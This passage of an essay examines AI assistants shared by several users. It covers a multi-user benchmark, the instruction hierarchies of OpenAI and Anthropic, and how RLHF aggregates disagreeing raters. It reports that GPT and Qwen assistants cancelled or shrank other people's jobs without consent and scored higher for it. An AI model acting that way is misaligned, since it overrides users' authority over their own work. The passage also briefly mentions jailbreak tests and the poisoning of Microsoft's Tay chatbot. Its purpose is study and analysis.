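|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research jobs | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
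| Software changes | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic, facts arrive in one call | 83.3% | 71.1% | 88.7% | 85.2% |
| Clinic, facts arrive over several calls | 84.6% | 70.2% | 59.6% | 44.8% |

In the group orders, the shared assistant honoured the special request about twice as often as the separate assistants did.

The separate assistants in these figures could message each other. Without messages, they did far worse on research jobs, with Opus 5 reaching only 7% and Sonnet 5 only 2%. In the clinic, however, Opus 5 did better without messages (81.0% compared with 69.5%), perhaps because the assistants could still read shared patient notes and had fewer distractions.

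Separate assistants failed for several reasons. In the larger research teams, most never did anything. With Sonnet 5, the share that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In the group orders, the assistant that placed the order had nearly always been sent the special request, but the message had reached its working context before it paid in only 47–67% of cases. Orders honoured the request 56–68% of the time when the message had arrived and 19–36% of the time when it had not.

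Paliskara and colleagues then reran the failed group orders with a check that blocked payment until the assistant had read its messages. With the check, Opus 5 honoured the request in 73.1% of these orders, compared with 45.5% when they reran them unchanged. Appointing one assistant to place the order made almost no difference (47.4%).

Better instructions also helped. In the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told every assistant to insist on a same-day appointment, to act on what relatives said about a patient and to book before ending the call. The separate Opus 5 assistants then succeeded 95.3% of the time, compared with 84.3% for the shared assistant. This shows that much of the separate assistants' disadvantage came from not knowing what to do rather than from having different users. It does not show that separate assistants are better, because the shared assistant in that comparison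 did not have the extra instructions.

The scores do not measure whether anyone was treated fairly. In the research setting, the GPT and Qwen assistants cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher because the score is the total value of the finished work, based on what the experimenters decided each job was worth. An assistant that threw away Ben's papers would also score well if the experimenters valued a tidy table more than his accounts.

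The results suggest that Ana and Ben would be better served by one assistant that takes input from both of them, or by two assistants that must read each other's messages before either instructs the robot. A shared assistant also has access to what each of them has told it in private, so it needs to be much better than most of the models tested in Muses-Bench at keeping one user's private information from the other.

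### What developers tell their assistants to do

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules about whose instructions their models should follow. OpenAI describes its "chain of command" as a way to decide which instructions apply when those from OpenAI, developers and users conflict. A developer here is a company or person who builds a product on the model. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec has five levels of authority:

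1. **Root** rules come from OpenAI, and nobody can override them.
2. **System** rules also come from OpenAI, which can vary them between products or users.
3. **Developer** instructions come from whoever built the product.
4. **User** instructions come from the people who use it.
5. **Guidelines** are defaults that anyone can override, even by implication.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list later updates in December 2025 and August 2026, and neither summary mentions a change to this order.

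Within a level, a later message overrides an earlier one that it contradicts. This makes sense for one person, who may have changed their mind. But suppose Ana asks the assistant at six to have the robot clear the table, and Ben tells it at seven to leave everything where it is. Both messages have the user role, so under a literal reading of the rule, Ben's instruction replaces Ana's. Ana could reverse this at eight by repeating her request. The robot that gave each new answer a fixed weight had the same weakness of favoring whoever spoke last.

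Other parts of the Model Spec could lead to a better response. OpenAI wants the assistant to look for unstated conflicts, consider the plausible goals of other people affected, ask when the user's intent is unclear and prefer steps that are easy to reverse. A model that followed this advice might treat Ben's message as an objection to Ana's request rather than a correction of his own. It would then have to choose between this advice and the rule about later messages.

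When two root rules conflict, OpenAI's default is for the model to do nothing. This is a cautious way to handle dangerous requests, but using it to settle household disputes would always favour Ben, who wants nothing moved.

Anthropic published a constitution for its model Claude in January 2026. It names three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and users. The chapter *Understanding Principals* gives Anthropic the highest authority and says that each kind calls for different treatment and trust. Anthropic says the document also offers heuristics for weighing helpfulness to these principals against other values.

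Both companies' rankings treat Ana and Ben equally, because both are users. The rankings settle conflicts between a user and the company whose product the user is talking to, which are probably far more common today than conflicts between users. They can also help indirectly when users disagree, because a developer or operator outranks users. The firm that sells the household assistant could instruct it to let each resident decide about their own belongings, and a hospital could tell its assistant that the pharmacist decides about medication.

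These rankings resemble robot rules about role more than rules about ownership, because they depend on a person's relationship to the product rather than on whose things or body the decision affects. If Ana set up the assistant and wrote its standing instructions, she might count as its operator and outrank Ben even on who may read his letters. The earlier objection to letting a robot's buyer decide everything also applies here, so a developer would need to protect some of each user's decisions from whoever configures the assistant.

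Both sets of rules describe intended behavior. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and Anthropic says Claude might not always live up to its constitution.

### Adding the robot methods to assistants

Neither ranking requires the assistant to combine users' judgments or compare their reasons by a fixed procedure, as some of the robots do. Developers could add several of these methods, but each needs information that a single user role does not carry:

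| Robot method | What the assistant would need |
|---|---|
| Count each person's latest answer once | A verified name on every message |
| Let owners decide about their own things | Verified names, and a record of who owns each file, event or account |
| Learn which norms apply in which context | The time, place or project to which each instruction refers |
| Weigh the users' reasons | A record of who gave each reason and who may hear it |

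Verified names seem the most urgent item in the table, because the others depend on knowing who said what. The application could attach the names, just as OpenAI's applications already set each message's role, which the model cannot change. With names and a rule that a message replaces only an earlier message from the same person, the assistant could tell that Ana and Ben disagree. Yang and colleagues go further and propose that message formats include each person's identity, authority and right to see information. They have not tested such a format, and their mixed results with a list of identities in the prompt suggest that models would also need training to use it.

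Ownership should be easier for an office assistant to determine than for a robot. Baxter had to infer who owned what, while a computer system usually records who created a document and who may edit it. The system can also enforce these permissions: if Ana asks the assistant to delete Ben's folder, the file system can block the deletion even if she has persuaded the model to attempt it. Yang and colleagues recommend external checks of this kind. Such checks would not settle a dispute over a document that Ana and Ben both own, which is a shared item like the dining table.

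Context may be harder to infer for an assistant than for a robot, because a chat contains only what people type. Ben's "leave everything as it is" could apply to tonight, to Sundays or to the whole of January while he does his taxes. The assistant could store each instruction with its date and topic, and ask about the scope when it matters. It would then have to choose which details to keep, as the robot does.

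Argument seems the best match for a language model, which can pick out reasons from ordinary conversation. The model would still have to count a repeated reason only once and use private reasons without revealing them. OpenAI says that ChatGPT never shares a user's personal memory with anyone in a group chat. That keeps the letter about Ben's health private, but Ben may also want the assistant to take the letter into account.

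A shared assistant could ask Ben privately what it may tell Ana, and ask Ana whether the sideboard would do. It can send both messages in seconds, even if Ben or Ana is out, whereas a robot that relies on speech can ask only people in the room. The assistant should wait for both replies before it tells the robot to move anything.

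## Training one assistant on many people's preferences

The developer of Ana and Ben's assistant trained it on other people's judgments before Ana and Ben used it. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see two answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer. The developer fits a reward function to their choices, then trains the model to give answers that score well. Raters often disagree, and the fitting step resolves their disagreements in a way that few developers chose deliberately.

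### What a single reward does to a split

The fit normally assumes the Bradley-Terry model, which is the softmax rule for two options:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Suppose 60% of raters slightly prefer answer A, by 1 unit of benefit, while 40% strongly prefer answer B, by 10 units. If each rater always picks their favourite, A gets 60% of the votes, and the best-fitting rewards differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, in favour of A. But A brings an average benefit of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and B brings 0.4 × 10 = 4, so B is better by 3.4. The fitted rewards favour A because every vote counts equally, however strong the rater's preference.

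Recruiting more raters would not help. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such choices, even with unlimited data. The result here would improve if raters were less consistent. If people chose as randomly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the 60% would pick A only 73% of the time, because their preference is weak, while the 40% would almost always pick B. B would then get 56% of the votes and score 0.25 higher than A.

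Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, studied this noisier case. They describe the fitted reward as belonging to a "mythical user", and ask how far serving that user can fall short of the best possible average benefit. If differences in benefit can be as large as 10 units and each person makes one comparison, any method can fall short by a factor of about 5 in the worst case. RLHF can do much worse because developers also keep the trained model close to its starting point, which can make the shortfall grow exponentially with the size of those differences. Nash learning, an alternative that trains a model toward a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in head-to-head votes, stays close to the factor of 5. These worst-case results don't show how much a typical assistant loses.

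With three or more answers, even the majority's favorite can lose. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the fitted reward ranks answers by their Borda count, the average share of votes that an answer wins against the alternatives. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people. Two rank red first, then green, then blue, and three rank blue first, then red, then green. Across all the pairwise comparisons, red gets 7 votes, blue 6 and green 2, so red ranks first although three of the five people like blue best.

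The same example shows why raters might lie. Suppose the two who like red actually think green is the worst colour. If they had said so, blue would have won 8 to 7. By ranking green second instead, they make red win.

### When the split has a cause

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the data. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on its customers' feedback. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to leave it out. The omission is slightly more convenient for most users, but it seriously hurts the students who need the money.

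The 60/40 split could have a similar cause. For example, the request might be about papers on a dining table, where answer A is to put them away and answer B is to ask first whose they are. The 60% who prefer A might live alone and find the question slightly tiresome, while the 40% who prefer B share a home.

| What the assistant recommends | Average benefit |
|---|---|
| A to everyone, as the fitted reward implies | 0.6 |
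| B to everyone | 4.0 |
| A to people who live alone, B to people who share | 4.6 |

A single reward for each answer ranks the answers the same way for everyone, so no set of reward values can reach 4.6. To reach it, the developer would have to record how each rater lives, and the assistant would have to find out how each user lives. The robot that learned to treat Fridays and Sundays differently needed the same kind of fix.

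Some developers go further and estimate a separate reward function for each user. Each user provides too little data to train a whole model, so, according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), these methods describe a user as a mixture of a few components shared across users and infer the mixture from a handful of choices. This works well for answers Ana and Ben read separately, but it does not settle what happens to the table they share.

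### Keeping a spread of rewards

Distributional preference learning, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, gives each answer a range of scores. In the simpler of its two versions, each answer has a mean μ and a spread σ, and training fits them to the raters' choices with this formula:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. A wide spread means some raters would score the answer high and others low. More data would not remove this spread, so it indicates a real split, much as a narrow belief interval centred near 0.5 does.

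The method can't recover average benefit either. If 60% of users vote for A, the method must give A a mean that is higher than B's by about a quarter of their combined spread. A gap of 0.25 with a spread of 1 fits the vote, and so does a gap of 2.5 with a spread of 10. A has the higher mean in every case, but only comparisons with other answers can narrow down the size of the gap.

The spread is useful for caution. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which raters judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, and did not tell the reward model which was which. They then tested it on jailbreaks, prompts that try to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. These are the results for the more flexible version of the method:

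| Reward model trained on both halves | Scores the harmful answer higher | Agrees with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, bottom 1% of the range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Keeping the spread made results slightly worse until the researchers judged each answer by the bottom of its range. The hidden context was also a difference in instructions, so the test provides little evidence about groups of people with different values. Scoring by the bottom 1% nearly gives a veto to whoever dislikes an answer most. That is sensible for dangerous requests, but for household chores it would rule out nearly anything that either Ana or Ben objected to.

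Later methods preserve disagreement among raters in other ways. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains a small set of reward functions so that the share scoring an answer higher matches the share of raters who prefer it. Sets of two to four functions matched the votes on new prompts better than any single function could, and the method doesn't need a record of who cast which vote. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) instead models how strongly people hold their preferences. This raised overall performance by 11.2 points on one small model, Pythia-2.8B, while preserving the preferences of subgroups.

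### Disagreement that never reaches the data

Developers also lose disagreement when they clean their data. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate a chatbot's answers to prompts about gender. Raters of the same answer gave different scores in 85.3% of cases, although this counts a 4 and a 5 out of 5 as different. Models trained on every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than models trained on the majority's rating. Some of that gain may come from having more data, since each answer had about three ratings.

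More disagreement is lost before anyone rates an answer. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between answers that reflected different values, such as a religious or a secular reply to someone who is grieving. People's choices varied widely within every country, but the English answers of 21 language models did not, and they matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model wrote four answers to the same prompt, the set included one with traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Raters can't choose an answer they aren't shown, so a model trained in the standard way could not learn these preferences. Asking a model for four answers with diverse values raised the figure to 60%, and Zhang and colleagues used this technique to collect 233,319 new comparisons.

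Even with good data, a developer has to decide how an assistant should answer when people disagree. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) distinguishes three aims: presenting the range of views, answering faithfully from a requested viewpoint, and giving each answer as often as people do. Only 29 of the 70 works it reviewed specified both an aim and a group of real people to test it against. The paper also shows that an average can hide errors about particular groups. If 80% of one half of the population and 20% of the other half favour an option, a model that swaps the two figures still predicts the overall 50% perfectly.

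In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) pursued the third aim with a small model and American survey questions. Training reduced the average distance between the model's answers and the public's from 0.22 to 0.13 on questions it had not seen. But making the untrained model less confident in all its answers reduced the distance to 0.17. Another model, which Jo trained on answers from a quiz show, lost some of its creative ability. Matching the share of people who hold each view suits survey research better than it suits shared decisions. With Ana and Ben split evenly, such an assistant would take turns crudely, by having the table cleared on a random half of evenings.

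### Why people exaggerate to a shared assistant

All of these methods assume that people report their preferences honestly. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, examine what happens if they don't. In an assistance game, a robot tries to benefit a person, called the principal, but first has to learn what that person wants. A lone principal benefits from being honest because the robot has the same goal. When there are several principals, the robot maximises their total benefit while each wants the best result for themselves, so a principal may gain by misreporting their preferences.

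In the earlier example, moving the papers is worth +6 to Ana and −8 to Ben. If Ana claims +10, the total rises from −2 to +2 and the robot moves the papers. Ben can respond by claiming −20, and since exaggerating carries no penalty, neither has a reason to stop.

People can manipulate demonstrations in the same way. Suppose the robot copies the average of two demonstrations, and Ana wants it to clear eight of the ten things on the table while Ben wants it to clear two. If both demonstrate what they want, it clears five. To raise the average to eight, Ana would have to clear 2 × 8 − 2 = 14 things, so she clears all ten and raises it to six. If Ben then clears nothing, the robot clears five again, but it has learned something false about what each of them wants. Fickinger and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated grid, where a person whose goals conflicted with another's did best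 by taking a route they would not have chosen alone.

Gibbard proved that a voting rule under which nobody ever gains by misreporting their preferences must let one person decide, restrict the choice to two outcomes, or pick at random between rules of those kinds. A plain vote on whether to move the papers has only two outcomes, so Ana would gain nothing by lying, but she and Ben would tie.

The proposed remedy is to learn from actions that have consequences for the person who takes them. Ana could exaggerate by clearing all ten things, but she would have to do the work and lose the two things she wanted left out. In a follow-up with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) calculated the effect for three people voting on three options. A voter whose favourite has no other support can sometimes gain by backing their second choice. When votes are only announcements, this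 is true for a third of all possible preferences. If each voter also gets their own choice once, and that matters as much to them as the group's result, the share falls to a ninth. When the action matters enough compared with what the robot does later, acting honestly is always the voter's best choice.

Judging how much people care about something by the effort they put into it works better for robots than for preference training, because a rater loses nothing by clicking on the wrong answer to a stranger's question. But it can mislead a robot at home. Someone with a bad back may clear the table less often because it is harder for them, and would then seem to care less about it.

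Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) proved in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that one rater who lies strategically can make the result of an existing RLHF method almost arbitrarily bad. But with k raters, a method that fully removes the incentive to lie can do k times worse than the best policy. Their compromise fits a reward function to each rater and takes the median of each weight across raters. If five people's weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the last person claims 500 instead, the mean jumps from 3 to 102 while the median stays at 3. Under certain assumptions, the method comes close to the best policy as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow. It would not protect Ana and Ben, because the median of two numbers is their average.

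### Statements that divided groups accept

An assistant could also look for something that everyone accepts. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to do this with 3,211 people in the United Kingdom, in groups of four or five. Each person wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower speed limits, and the model drafted 16 statements for the group. A reward model used each person's written opinion to predict how far they would agree with each draft, and the system picked the draft with the highest average predicted agreement. Predicting agreement separately for each person lets the reward model account for disagreement within the group.

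About half of the rounds began with people on both sides of the question. In 40.8% of those rounds, everyone at least somewhat agreed with one of the system's statements. People preferred the best statement to the best opinion written by another group member 65% of the time. When the researchers secretly left someone's opinion out, that person's agreement was about half a point lower on a seven-point scale, so the statements reflected the particular group. Choosing the draft that the most reluctant member would like best, instead of the one with the highest average, made no reliable difference.

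Agreeing on a statement is easier than agreeing on an action. In a published example about speed limits, one of three people wanted lower limits to cut pollution and deaths. The system's statement sided with the majority by calling current limits appropriate, and it responded to the minority view only by suggesting that drivers be educated about pollution. Similarly, Ana and Ben could both endorse "shared spaces should be tidy and people should respect each other's papers", but that statement would not determine what the robot should do.

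*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor, Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. It predicts how each person would rank the draft statements and holds a simulated election, partly because adding up scores rewards people who overstate their feelings. Participants can criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that, in tests with 5,734 UK residents, people rated its statements higher than those of human mediators. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56% preferred them. Groups also ended up less divided. The first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, while the revised ones gave minority views somewhat more weight.

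People may feel ignored when an assistant speaks for them. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) studied 24 Korean groups, each with three senior members and one junior. When an AI system relayed the junior's view anonymously, the seniors discounted it as machine-made and the junior felt ignored. If the assistant told Ana about Ben's objection in its own words, she might likewise dismiss it more easily than if Ben had told her himself.

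### Where the comparison with robots breaks down

Developers who train an assistant on people's preferences repeat several of the robots' mistakes. They leave out the context behind a choice, and they pool the raters' clicks much as the robot pooled Ana's and Ben's instructions. People's ratings may also differ from their behavior, since a rater can reward the answer that sounds considerate but prefer the quick one at home.

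The household has an advantage over a public assistant because Ana and Ben can answer a question tonight, see what the robot does and object tomorrow. They also form a community in Malle's sense, because they make demands of each other. Most of an assistant's raters and users never meet, and there is no membership list for checking whether "enough" of them share a norm. The result therefore depends on whom the developer recruits. In the earlier example, the gap of 0.41 would have been zero if the developer had recruited as many raters who live alone as raters who share a home.

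Dividing the public into demographic groups doesn't produce communities either. Ali and colleagues measured how much raters of the same gender, ethnicity or political leaning agreed about toxicity. Agreement within the groups ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Local norms or common limits

One response is to let each community set its own norms for the assistant. *Societal and technological progress* (2025) argues that people in diverse societies live together by relying on conventions and institutions, without agreeing on values. An assistant that has learned only one community's norms will seem rude or obtuse in another. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) distinguishes conventions that hold within a single family from those that hold among strangers. A rule about Ben's papers is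 clearly a family convention, so raters in another country should not decide it.

The argument for common limits is that some communities would ask for harmful things. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from Twitter users, and within a day a group of pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks. Fickinger and colleagues point out that the pranksters' messages were extreme and very numerous. A household can also agree on something that harms an outsider, such as having the robot open a neighbour's post.

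Defenders of local norms reply that common limits are also some group's local norms. In the study by Ali and colleagues, men rated the same answers as 18% less toxic than women did, so anyone setting a universal limit on toxic answers has to favor one group's judgment over the other's. Defenders of common limits can answer that someone sets local norms too, often whoever has the most power, as with the landlord and the lodger.

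A natural compromise is to enforce only the limits everyone agrees on. A result in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) suggests that ordinary training could learn these. If every rater prefers one option to another, the preferred option has the higher Borda count, so the fitted reward ranks it higher however much people disagree about everything else. But the guarantee requires unanimity. Suppose 99 raters rank a safe answer just above a harmful one, and one rater puts the harmful answer first and the safe one last. With more than 100 answers to rank, the harmful one gets the higher Borda count. A language model can write far more than 100 answers, so developers should state the important limits explicitly and not rely on the reward to include them.

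The best arrangement is probably a short list of limits shared by every group, with local norms for the rest. The shared limits would protect each person's body, privacy and belongings, as well as people outside the group. Developers' rules already have roughly this form, since some bind every user and others are only defaults.
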